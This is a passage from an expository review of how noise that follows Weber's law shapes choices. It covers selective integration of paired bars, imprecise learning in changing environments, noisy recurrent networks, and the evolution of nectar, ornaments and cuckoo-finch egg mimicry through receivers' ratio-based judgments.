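A, B and C each add up to 270. But A is taller than B in two of the three pairs, B is taller than C in two, and C is taller than A in two. If the agent counts only half the height of the shorter bar in each pair, A scores 30 + 90 + 120 = 240 against B, and B scores 120 + 30 + 45 = 195. B beats C and C beats A by the same score. As with the paired numbers of Mezzadri and Woodford, neither constant nor proportional noise in the separate percepts could produce this cycle.

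In an experiment with 28 people and nine pairs of bars per trial, participants chose, 61% to 63% of the time, the option that won more pairs. Slowing the display did not remove this tendency, so a lack of time to see the bars does not seem to explain it. To test weak transitivity properly, Tsetsos and colleagues had another 21 people judge the same three options many times, with the bars standing for a job candidate's intelligence, motivation and experience. Eleven violated weak transitivity significantly. Only three failed a stricter test, which allows for people whose preferences change from moment to moment but are consistent at each moment. The researchers consider that test too conservative for their task.

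People were also 23 percentage points more accurate when the taller side was the more variable one than when it was the steadier one. Selective integration predicts this difference because a variable option wins some pairs by a wide margin and its low bars are discounted. A rule that only counts how many pairs each side wins does not predict it.

### Why discarding information can help

Tsetsos and colleagues show that discarding part of the evidence can improve accuracy when, besides the noise in the heights themselves, there is late noise, which enters as the agent adds up the heights. Without late noise, discarding evidence is wasteful. In one of their simulations, the agent sees 12 pairs of bars averaging 100 on one side and 95 on the other, with a standard deviation of 10. The table gives approximate accuracy for these settings. The constant late noise has a standard deviation of 15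 per bar on each side. In the last column, the late noise is instead proportional to the final totals and matched to the constant noise for the agent that counts every bar in full.

| Agent | No late noise (%) | Constant late noise (%) | Proportional late noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every bar in full | 89 | 75 | 75 |
| Counts half of each shorter bar | 86 | 84 | 85 |

Discounting the shorter bars more than triples the average gap between the two totals, so late noise is less likely to reverse their order. But it also lets a side win by being slightly taller more often, even if it is shorter on average.

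Tsetsos and colleagues simulated only constant noise. Like Juechems and colleagues, they had to assume that limited resources stop the agent from scaling up all its values until the noise is negligible. Proportional noise makes this assumption unnecessary. Multiplying every height by the same factor doesn't help, because the noise grows along with the totals, but discounting the shorter bars still helps because it changes the ratio between the totals. So the case for selective integration is, if anything, stronger under Weber's law.

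If people discount losing values to protect themselves from late noise, people with more late noise should discount more. Tsetsos and colleagues found this in all four of their experiments, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. When they simulated data without this relationship, their fitting method did not create one. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reports a similar but weaker correlation in a different task. Both results show that late noise and discounting are correlated, but not that the noise causes people to discount.

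Selective integration may also apply only to certain tasks. Mezzadri and Woodford fitted several models, including selective integration, to people's comparisons of paired numbers, and other models described most participants better.

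## Learners in environments that change without warning

In the simulations described so far, the quality of each option stays fixed, but many agents have to learn by trial and error in surroundings that change. Suppose a lever has given a reward on eight pulls in ten and now fails twice in a row. This would happen 4% of the time with a working lever, so it may be bad luck, or the lever could have stopped working. The learner risks abandoning a good lever if it reacts too quickly and continuing to pull a bad one if it reacts too slowly.

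A learner in an environment that changes without warning can see every payout perfectly and still make errors, because it may miscalculate how far each outcome should change its beliefs. Findling, Chopin and Koechlin (2021), in *Imprecise neural computations as a source of adaptive behaviour in volatile environments*, argued that such errors can help, provided they follow Weber's law.

### What an optimal learner has to compute

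*A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* distinguishes stochasticity, the randomness of individual outcomes, from volatility, which is how quickly or how often the underlying values change. An efficient learner has to estimate both, because a surprising outcome is weak evidence of a change when outcomes are very random and stronger evidence when the underlying values change often.

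The calculation is easy if the learner already knows the volatility. Suppose one of two rules, A or B, is in force, and the rule switches with probability h after each outcome. If the learner gives rule A a probability of p after seeing an outcome, then before the next outcome it should lower or raise this to

(1 − h)p + h(1 − p)

With h = 0.03, for example, a belief of 99% falls to 96%. This adjustment after every outcome stops the learner from becoming too certain to change its mind.

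When the volatility h is unknown, the learner must keep a separate belief for every combination of rule and volatility. With 24 possible rules and 100 candidate values of h, the learner has 2,400 beliefs. If the volatility can itself change, at an unknown rate with 100 candidate values, there are 240,000. Soltani and Koechlin (2021), in *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, review models with two or three such layers and doubt that brains could run them, because the calculations quickly become intractable. They have similar doubts about shortcuts that other researchers have proposed, such as looking for individual moments of change.

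### Imprecision that grows with the change in belief

The model in the 2021 paper, known as the Weber-imprecision model, does not estimate volatility at all. As Findling (2018), in the thesis *Computational learning noise in human decision-making*, describes it, the learner assumes that the world is stable but makes errors when it updates its beliefs. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent variable sequence identification for cognitive models with neural network estimators*, give the rule for the size of the errors. After each outcome, the imprecision ε is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and

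μ + λd

where d is the distance between the learner's beliefs on the previous trial and on this one, and μ and λ are constants. This has the same form as the standard deviation σ₀ + wx for perceptual noise, with μ as the floor and the change in belief in place of the magnitude.

The imprecision acts as the probability that another rule replaces the one the learner has in mind. With two rules, ε takes the place of h in the formula above. Unlike perceptual noise, which is as likely to make a percept too high as too low, this imprecision always moves belief towards the alternatives.

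Pan and colleagues simulated the model on a task with three stimuli and four possible actions. Each stimulus has a different correct action, which gives 24 possible mappings, and the mapping changes with a probability of 3% per trial, or about once every 33 trials. Correct actions always earned a reward in their version, whereas rewards were sparser in the 2021 paper. The agent raises its belief in each action to the power β and picks actions with probabilities proportional to the results. The average β was 5 in *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators* (2024), the preprint of the same study. At that value, an agent that gives two actions 60% and 40% picks the first 88% of the time.

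### Ten confirmations, then a change

A simplified version with two rules, A and B, shows the effect of the imprecision. Each outcome points to the correct rule 80% of the time, so an outcome in favour of A multiplies the odds of A by four. The learner starts by giving A a probability of 50%, sees ten outcomes in favour of A, and then sees only outcomes in favour of B. The calculation uses the preprint's average values, 0.05 for μ and 1.22 for λ. It measures d as the change in the probability of A and sets ε to the middle of its range each time.

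The table gives the probability of rule A just after each outcome. The exact learner assumes a stable world and makes no errors. The constant learner's ε consists only of the floor, so it is always 2.5%.

| Outcome | Exact learner (%) | Constant imprecision (%) | Weber imprecision (%) | Weber learner's ε (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, for A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 21 |
| 2nd, for A | 94 | 94 | 89 | 16 |
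| 5th, for A | almost 100 | 99 | 96 | 9 |
| 10th, for A | almost 100 | 99 | 98 | 6 |
| 11th, for B | almost 100 | 88 | 73 | 14 |
| 12th, for B | almost 100 | 61 | 33 | 23 |
| 13th, for B | almost 100 | 27 | 15 | 18 |

The Weber learner's imprecision shrinks as its belief settles, more than doubles at the first contradicting outcome, and peaks at the second, when the belief moves furthest. By then the learner favours rule B. The constant learner needs three contradicting outcomes to favour rule B, and the exact learner needs eleven because it must first offset all ten confirming outcomes.

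This calculation sets every ε to its average, so in this version the benefit doesn't depend on the errors being random. The learner drops the outdated rule because imprecision adds doubt at the right time.

It doesn't clearly depend on Weber's law either. The Weber learner is less precise than the constant one on every trial, so the comparison also reflects the total amount of error. A constant learner with an ε of 6%, the Weber learner's value at the tenth outcome, also stops favoring rule A at the twelfth, when its probability for rule A is 39%. Keeping ε the same in calm and changing periods amounts to a fixed assumption about volatility, and it is optimal when that assumption is correct. If ε is too high for the environment, the learner discards good evidence during calm periods, and if it is too low, the learner reacts too slowly to change.

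Proportional imprecision adjusts to the environment to some extent. Take a learner with no floor (μ = 0) that is already nearly certain of rule A, and call the small probability it gives to rule B its doubt. An exact learner cuts its doubt to a quarter after each confirming outcome and multiplies it by four after each contradicting one. With λ = 1.22, the average imprecision leaves 71% of the doubt after a confirmation and multiplies it by 5.8 after a contradiction. The imprecise learner therefore needs four confirmations to reduce its doubt as much as an exact learner does with one, and a single contradiction cancels about five confirmations. The longer the run of confirmations, the more contradictions it takes to change the learner's mind. Under constant imprecision, doubt soon reaches a minimum, so the same few contradictions are enough to change the learner's mind after ten confirmations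 or a thousand.

The right value of λ depends on how reliable the feedback is, though. When outcomes are right 80% of the time, a learner gets only four confirmations for each misleading outcome. If it needs five to recover from each misleading outcome, it never becomes certain, even in an environment that never changes. With λ = 0.5, it needs only about two.

### How well the model performs and fits

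According to Findling's thesis, the noisy learner performs as well as an optimal Bayesian model that infers the volatility, and better explains people's behaviour in changing environments. Soltani and Koechlin's review describes the 2021 results as near-optimal behaviour and the best account of human performance. They conclude that efficient learning does not require inferring volatility. Koechlin also co-authored the 2021 paper, so the review is not an independent assessment.

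The model's good performance shows that a learner could manage without estimating volatility, but only its fit to people's choices suggests that people do. Fitting better than the optimal model is also a fairly modest achievement, since people fall short of optimal learning in many ways, and a model that includes errors has an advantage over one that doesn't.

The model is easy to simulate but hard to fit. A researcher sees a person's choices but not the mapping the person has in mind, so calculating how well the model predicts the choices requires summing over every possible sequence of mappings. With 24 mappings, there are 63 trillion sequences after ten trials. The 2021 paper approximated this sum by tracking a sample of the possibilities. Pan and colleagues trained a neural network to do the same job on simulated data, where they knew the true mapping. Their network identified the agent's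 current mapping 54.7% of the time, compared with 45% for the earlier method and 4% for guessing. So even when the model is correct, a researcher can't be very confident about what the learner believed on a given trial.

### Constant and proportional errors in people's learning

Findling and Wyart (2024) directly compare constant and proportional noise in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*. They had people choose repeatedly between two slot-machine arms that paid from 1 to 99 points and whose average payouts drifted over time. They analysed the choices of 198 people after excluding 32 others with very low scores.

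Their model of the learner keeps an expected reward Q for each arm. When an arm pays r, its expected reward becomes

Q + α(r − Q) + error

where α is the learning rate and r − Q is the prediction error, the difference between the reward and what the learner expected. In one version of the model there is no random error. In another it is Gaussian with a constant standard deviation, and in a third its standard deviation is ζ|r − Q|, a fixed fraction ζ of the prediction error's size.

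The version with noise proportional to the gap between expected and actual payouts explained people's choices best. With ζ = 0.25, someone who expects 50 points and receives 60 typically makes an error of 2.5 points when updating their estimate. If the payout is 90, the typical error is 10 points. A learner with constant noise would typically make equally large errors after both payouts, and would keep making them even when every payout matched its expectation exactly.

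Noise proportional to the prediction error also doesn't depend on where the utility scale places its zero. Adding 100 points to every payout raises the expected rewards by 100 too, so the prediction errors and the noise stay the same. If an agent's utilities have an arbitrary zero, it is therefore safer to apply Weber's law to the prediction errors than to the utilities themselves.

The typical fraction was 0.37 for these 198 people and 0.25 for 29 people in an earlier laboratory experiment, reported in *Computational noise in reward-guided learning drives behavioral variability in volatile environments* by Findling, Skvortsova and colleagues. About 30% of what the model counts as noise comes from consistent biases, such as a person making the same mistake each time the same situation occurs. Sanborn and colleagues likewise caution that deterministic but imperfect calculations might also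 explain other evidence for errors in computation.

### Constant noise inside a neural network

The main part of Findling and Wyart's study used artificial neural networks, each with 48 units connected in a loop so that activity carried over from one step to the next. At every step, the program added an independent Gaussian error with a constant standard deviation σ to each unit's input. The researchers trained 50 networks at each noise level by rewarding good choices, then froze the connections and tested the networks on a harder task they had not been trained on.

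In one test, the networks first learned how eight symbols predicted which of two actions would be rewarded, seeing only one symbol per trial. They then saw sequences of different symbols and had to combine the evidence. Networks without noise based their decisions on the first symbol alone. Networks with σ = 1 combined the symbols and chose correctly 87% of the time, close to the 92% possible with perfect use of the evidence. Randomly switching off units during training, a standard way to make networks more robust, gave 85%.

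The other test resembles the lever problem. The networks learned to find the better of two arms, one giving a reward 95% of the time and the other 5%, and these probabilities never changed within a training game. In the test, the probabilities swapped halfway through the game. Networks without noise mostly failed to switch arms, while those with σ around 0.5 adapted quickly. More noise made them worse again. Noisy networks also did better when the probabilities swapped every 25 trials, and behaved as if they had raised their learning rate, although their training had never required this.

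The benefit comes partly from how noise shapes the connections during training and partly from the noise itself. When Findling and Wyart removed the noise after training, the networks became worse at combining symbols and slower to respond to a reversal. But networks trained on changing arms from the start did equally well with or without noise in training, and removing the noise after training improved their performance. A modeller who can train an agent in the conditions it will face therefore has little reason to add noise for this purpose.

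### Whether the benefit needs Weber's law

Each unit's noise was constant, so a network can gain these benefits without having Weber's law programmed into it. But the trained networks developed something similar. When Findling and Wyart fitted the three learning models to the networks' choices, the proportional version again fitted best, with a fraction of about 0.20. They also measured the noise directly, along the direction of activity that determines the choice, and it grew with the size of the update. In the symbol task, the effective noise was about three and a half times as large for the least reliable symbols as for the most reliable.

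The function that each unit applies to its input may be part of the explanation, because it flattens out at both ends. A small error in an input near zero passes through almost unchanged, but the same error in an input near 2 shrinks to about 7% of its size. A network that pushes its units to the extremes when the evidence is clear would therefore reduce its noise at those times. This cannot be the whole explanation, because networks trained without noise used the same function, and when the researchers added noise to them afterwards, it did not grow with the update. Findling and Wyart conclude that training shapes the noise, but leave the exact mechanism to further work.

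One proposed explanation is that noise that grows with the size of each update helps networks abandon outdated choices, because a surprise causes a large update and the extra noise then destabilises the old pattern of activity. This is plausible, but removing the noise also removes its scaling, so comparing networks with and without noise can't separate the two effects. One could separate them by giving trained networks constant noise of the same average size, along the direction that determines the choice, and checking whether they still adapt.

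The evidence that noise benefits people is weaker. Among the 198 participants, those with the least noise scored lower than those with a moderate amount. The networks showed the same pattern, whereas the simple learning model predicts that less noise is always better. But the comparison is between different people, so the least noisy participants may have scored lower for some other reason.

### Do people and rats estimate volatility after all?

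*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, a later study from Wyart's group, found that people change both their imprecision and how much they explore, depending on the kind of uncertainty they face. An agent with one λ for all environments would not reproduce the change in imprecision. Models in which the learner allows for its own imprecision fitted people's choices worse, which suggests that people adjust their imprecision without being aware of it.

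Contrary to the 2021 paper, *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* argues that people do respond to the volatility of their environment, though only roughly. The experiment varied volatility and random noise in the outcomes separately. People learned faster when volatility was high, as they should, but they also learned faster when outcomes were noisier, when they should have slowed down. The researchers suggest that this happens because people mistake noise for volatility.

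A learner with Weber imprecision might make the same mistake without estimating volatility. If it assumes that outcomes are always equally reliable, a misleading outcome shifts its beliefs and increases its imprecision as much as a real change does. The experiment's main result may therefore fit both accounts.

Rats seem to handle noise better. In a study published in July 2026 and summarised in CNRS's *How does the brain adapt to uncertainty?*, rats chose between two levers whose chances of reward sometimes swapped. They learned faster when rewards were reliable and slower when they were noisy, according to *how the brain tunes its learning rate under uncertainty*, an account from IGF, one of the institutes involved. A model that estimates both stochasticity and volatility on every trial reproduced this behaviour, but models with a fixed learning rate did not.

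These results are evidence against a learner that ignores how reliable its outcomes are. They are weaker evidence against Weber imprecision in general, because its effective learning rate also varies. A Weber learner that knew how reliable each outcome was would change its beliefs less after an unreliable one and learn more slowly when rewards were noisy. To do this, it would need to estimate stochasticity, but not necessarily volatility.

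## Flowers, mates and mimics: what evolves when receivers compare by ratio

When an animal chooses between living things, such as flowers or mates, its mistakes affect which of them reproduce, and small biases can add up over generations. Biologists call the choosing animal the receiver and the trait it judges, such as nectar sweetness or tail length, the signal.

Suppose a receiver compares two signals, one a unit stronger than the other, and the signaller it chooses leaves offspring like itself. With constant noise (σ = 1), the receiver chooses the stronger signal about 76% of the time, whatever the signal strength. With proportional noise (w = 0.1), it does so 75% of the time for 10 against 11, 63% for 20 against 21 and 57% for 40 against 41. If the stronger type starts as 1% of the population and receivers meet random pairs, it becomes the majority after 11 generations under constant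 noise at any signal strength. Under proportional noise, this takes 11 generations when the weaker signal is 10, 19 when it is 20 and 35 when it is 40.

Receivers still choose the stronger signal more often under proportional noise, so the noise alone never stops a signal from growing. Growth stops only if it also harms the signaller. Suppose each extra unit does as much harm as losing 5 percentage points of the choices. Under constant noise, an extra unit always gains 26 points, so the signal should keep growing. Under proportional noise, the gain falls to 5 points at about level 56, and growth should stop there.

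If each unit of signal takes half a point more to produce than the one before, the signal stops growing under both models, at a level of about 52 with constant noise and 24 with proportional noise. A signal that has stopped growing is therefore not by itself evidence of Weber's law.

### Why nectar is dilute

Many bats prefer sweeter nectar, up to about 60% sugar, yet the plants they pollinate typically offer about 20%. To find out why, Nachev and colleagues (2017), in *Cognition-mediated evolution of low-quality floral nectars*, let artificial flowers evolve based on the choices of wild long-tongued bats. According to *An Ingenious Experiment of Jungle Bats* (2017), a popular account of the study, the researchers put 23 film canisters in the Costa Rican rainforest, each with a pump that dispensed sugar water and sensors that identified visiting bats by their radio tags.

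Each flower had four virtual genes that set the concentration of its nectar. When a bat flew from one flower to another, a computer treated the trip as pollination and combined the two flowers' genes into virtual seeds, so popular flowers produced more seeds. The next night the computer drew 23 seeds at random and adjusted the nectar to match their genes. Whether the flowers started with dilute or concentrated nectar, they reached intermediate concentrations within 10 to 12 generations.

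The researchers also simulated the process with virtual bats. The simulations reproduced the result only when the bats' value functions were nonlinear, so that each extra gram of sugar added less to what the bats sensed, according to the paper's abstract (reprinted in *Clever bat experiment explains why plants tend to produce dilute nectar*, 2017).

The simulations support a magnitude effect, but they can't show whether it comes from a compressed scale or from growing noise. They also don't require an exponent of exactly 1. In earlier experiments, Nachev and colleagues estimated exponents above 1 for two species of long-tongued bat. With an exponent of 2, the reward for a small increase in sweetness would be a sixteenth as large at level 40 as at level 10, compared with a quarter as large under Weber's law.

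The researchers also varied competition by releasing groups of either three or nine bats onto the flowers, and the larger groups selected for more dilute nectar. They attribute this to crowded bats often finding flowers that others have just drained, where a little extra volume is easier to notice. For the agent with w = 0.1, if crowding cuts the typical volume from 40 units to 10, the share of choices that go to a flower with one extra unit rises from 57% to 75%, while the advantage of sweeter nectar stays the same. Plants then do better by putting their resources into volume, which dilutes the nectar. Under constant noise, an extra unit of volume would give a plant the same advantage whether flowers were full or nearly empty.

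Hunger could have contributed, since bats that get less nectar may become less choosy. Comparing groups of three and nine doesn't separate the effect of hunger from that of perception.

Pyke and Waser, in *Comment on “Cognition-mediated evolution of low-quality floral nectars”* (2017), object that the paradox disappears under realistic assumptions about how nectar evolves. According to *Patterns of floral nectar standing crops allow plants to manipulate their pollinators*, they see no reason to expect plants to evolve whatever benefits their pollinators, and they prefer models of plant evolution in which pollinators forage optimally. They have a point, since the increasing resources needed to make sweeter nectar can stop it from getting sweeter even under constant noise. The effect of crowding is harder to explain by resources alone, because the number of bats doesn't change how much a plant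 needs to make sugar.

The experiment shows that bats' choices are enough to produce nectar of intermediate concentration. But it could not have detected an effect of insects on real plants, because the computer bred the flowers from bat visits alone. The biologist Nathan Muchhala therefore seems to have gone too far in thinking that the study ruled out other explanations, including the idea that dilute nectar keeps insects away.

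### Do ornaments stop growing or grow in larger steps?

In many species, females prefer males with larger ornaments or stronger calls, so these signals should grow over time. Worsley and colleagues describe two ways in which Weber's law might change this, both from Akre and Johnsen's 2014 review. As ornaments grow, females find it harder to tell similar males apart, so selection for still larger ornaments may weaken. Alternatively, females would notice only larger and larger increases, so ornaments might grow in bigger steps and evolve faster.

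We can't choose between these predictions using Weber's law alone, because it describes only what females perceive, and the outcome also depends on how males vary. With w = 0.1, females choose a male with a 10% longer tail about 75% of the time, however long the tails are. If mutations add a fixed number of centimetres, their advantage shrinks as tails get longer. If they add a fixed percentage, their advantage stays the same, and each mutation adds more centimetres as tails get longer.

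Whether tails stop growing also depends on how the drawbacks of a longer tail increase with its length. If each extra centimetre loses a male the equivalent of 5 percentage points of females' choices, a 10% increase loses him 5 points at 10 cm and 25 points at 50 cm, which cancels the whole advantage. If a 10% increase loses him 5 points at any length, tails never stop growing.

The second prediction also comes close to treating the JND as a hard threshold. Evolution strictly needs large steps only if females ignore every difference below the JND. If their perception is noisy instead, a small increase can still spread, though slowly.

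Males might also evolve a new feature instead of a larger ornament. *The perceptual effects of signal components*, a study of green swordtails, suggests this for the black margin on the male's sword, a long extension of the tail fin. Once extra length no longer attracts enough female attention to outweigh its disadvantages, a dark edge that makes length easier to judge may help the male more. The study finds that the margin is crucial for judging the sword's size, but this explanation of how the margin evolved is a hypothesis.

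Weber's law also leaves open why ornaments are so often large, because it lets females compare two small ornaments as well as two large ones with the same ratio. In *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection*, Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2013) point out that theoretical models predict reduced ornaments as often as exaggerated ones, although reduced ones are very rare in nature. *The Handicap Process Favors Exaggerated, Rather Than Reduced, Sexual Ornaments* breaks this symmetry by assuming that relative differences are easier to see in larger ornaments.

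That assumption amounts to an exponent below 1, the near miss to Weber's law. It may hold for some species, but Worsley and colleagues cite exponents above 1 for size in green swordtails and for the duration and intensity of sounds in treefrogs. A modeller who wants to explain a particular ornament can start from Weber's law but needs the exponent for that species and signal.

### Mimics and the eggs of cuckoo finches

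Receivers sometimes have to tell two signals apart rather than find the stronger one. Brood-parasitic birds lay their eggs in the nests of other species, and the hosts try to recognise and remove them. *Why and how to apply Weber's Law to coevolution and mimicry* (Dixit, Caves and colleagues, 2021) considers a parasitic egg with one more spot than the host's own eggs. If the host's eggs have 5 spots, the difference is a fifth, and if they have 20, it is a twentieth. The agent with w = 0.1 ranks the two eggs correctly 90% of the time in the first case and 63% in the second. The constant-noise agent is correct 76% of the time in both.

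When signals are strong, a less accurate copy can still fool the receiver. The proportional agent reaches 75% accuracy at a difference of 1 spot when the host's egg (the model) has 10 spots, and at a difference of 4 when it has 40. Dixit and colleagues therefore predict that copies of strong signals will be less accurate and more variable.

Mimics should always do better when signals are strong, but the species they mimic should benefit only if the mimicry is honest. Several species of poisonous millipede resemble one another, and all benefit when predators treat them alike, so Dixit and colleagues expect their signals to become stronger. But the hosts of parasitic birds benefit from telling their own eggs from the parasites', so their eggs should evolve fewer spots, and the parasites' eggs should then do the same.

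An imperfect deceptive mimic should also exceed its model rather than fall short of it. If the model has 3 spots, an agent with w = 0.25 tells it from a mimic with 2 spots 87% of the time, but from a mimic with 4 spots only 79%. Dixit and colleagues derive this asymmetry by assuming that receivers always measure the difference against the larger signal, or always against the smaller, but an agent with proportional noise shows it without either assumption.

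None of these effects appears under constant noise. Dixit and colleagues note that many models of mimicry consider only absolute differences, so those models cannot produce these effects.

The argument assumes that the gap between model and mimic stays the same as the signal gets stronger. If copying errors instead grow in proportion to the signal, so that a parasite misses by 1 spot in 5 and by 4 in 20, the ratio stays the same and the host gains nothing from having fewer spots. Other causes can produce the same trend. Strong signals may take more resources to produce or may attract predators, which would favor weaker signals even if receivers judged absolute differences. Dixit and colleagues suggest comparing places where model and mimic live together with places where only one lives, since selection by receivers should weaken the model's signal only where both are present.

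Tests of the argument have so far concerned perception, not evolution. In one apparent case, American robins rejected a dark blue egg more readily when they had fewer pale blue eggs of their own. The researchers cautiously suggested Weber's law as the explanation, because a larger clutch has a larger area of pale blue. But Dixit and colleagues object that the robins would recognise the foreign egg by its colour, and the law can't relate a difference in colour to a magnitude measured in area.

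In *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law*, Dixit, Apostol and colleagues (2022) report a better test, run in Zambia on the tawny-flanked prinia, a small bird that hosts the parasitic cuckoo finch. They replaced one egg in a prinia's nest with a similar egg from another prinia and checked for up to four days whether the bird removed it. They scored the complexity of each egg's pattern using six features, such as the number of markings and how much their positions varied.

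The birds rejected 19 eggs in the 119 experiments analysed. The exponent that best predicted rejection was 1.13, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.88. This interval excludes constant noise (an exponent of 0) but includes values both below and above the exponent of 1 that Weber's law predicts. The researchers had weighted the six features so that differences in complexity predicted rejection as well as possible. That weighting should have favoured absolute over relative differences, if it favoured either, but relative differences still predicted rejection better.

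This doesn't mean that prinias should evolve simpler eggs. Their eggs are already more complex than those of cuckoo finches, so simpler patterns would make them more like the parasite's. For instance, if the host's eggs score 20 for complexity and the parasite's score 15, reducing the host's score to 17 shrinks both the difference and the ratio. The prediction that hosts' signals should weaken applies where the parasite's eggs closely match or exceed the host's in the trait, and it still needs to be tested in such a species.

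### What a mistake costs the receiver

An error that barely matters to a receiver can matter a great deal to a signaller. If the strength of a flower's signal equals the reward it offers, a receiver with w = 0.1 that chooses between flowers offering 40 and 41 units picks the worse one 43% of the time. It loses 0.43 units on average, about 1% of the better reward. Whatever the two rewards are, its average loss is at most about 2.3% of the better one. But the flower that offers 41 is chosen only 57% of the time instead of every time, so it loses most of the benefit of being better.

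But the loss also depends on how the options are laid out and how much the receiver can use. Frog-eating bats find male túngara frogs, which gather in small ponds, by their mating calls. Hemingway, Ryan and Page (2018), in *Cognitive constraints on optimal foraging in frog-eating bats*, played recordings of choruses of one to six frogs to 17 bats, which chose between two speakers at a time. The bats flew to the larger chorus 72% of the time overall, and 88% of the time for two frogs against one, but only 50% for six against five.

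The relative difference between choruses predicted these choices better than the absolute difference, although using both worked better than either alone. Proportional noise alone doesn't fit every pair. An agent with w = 0.4 would choose two frogs over one 87% of the time, as the bats did, but it would choose six over one 98% of the time, whereas the bats did so only 79% of the time. Bats may prefer medium-sized choruses, where the frogs are less watchful than in small ones and easier to locate than in large ones. The experiment also gave them little reason to be accurate, because both speakers offered food at the same rate.

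An earlier experiment by Akre and colleagues tested how the same bat species chooses between calls within a pond. The calls differed in their number of "chucks", short notes that males add. Bats chose the call with more chucks about 70% of the time when the smaller number was about 0.4 times the larger. For choruses, they reached 70% at a ratio of about 0.6, so they could tell more similar options apart. Hemingway and colleagues think this is because choosing a pond matters more than choosing a call within it.

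That is plausible, though neither experiment measured the consequences of a wrong choice. Frogs in a chorus sit within centimetres of each other, so a bat that picks the wrong one loses part of a meal at most and has others nearby. Ponds are often several metres or more apart, and a bat typically perches near its chosen chorus and hunts from there. A bad choice of pond can therefore affect several meals or require another flight.

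A frog-eating bat eats at most about ten túngara frogs a night, so it may lose almost nothing by choosing the smaller of two large ponds. An agent with w = 0.4 that chooses between ponds of 20 and 25 frogs picks the smaller one 35% of the time. If it could eat every frog in the pond it chose, it would lose 1.7 frogs on average, but a bat that is full after ten loses nothing. A simulation without a limit on appetite would therefore overstate how much food bats lose to proportional noise when choosing between large ponds, where errors are most frequent.
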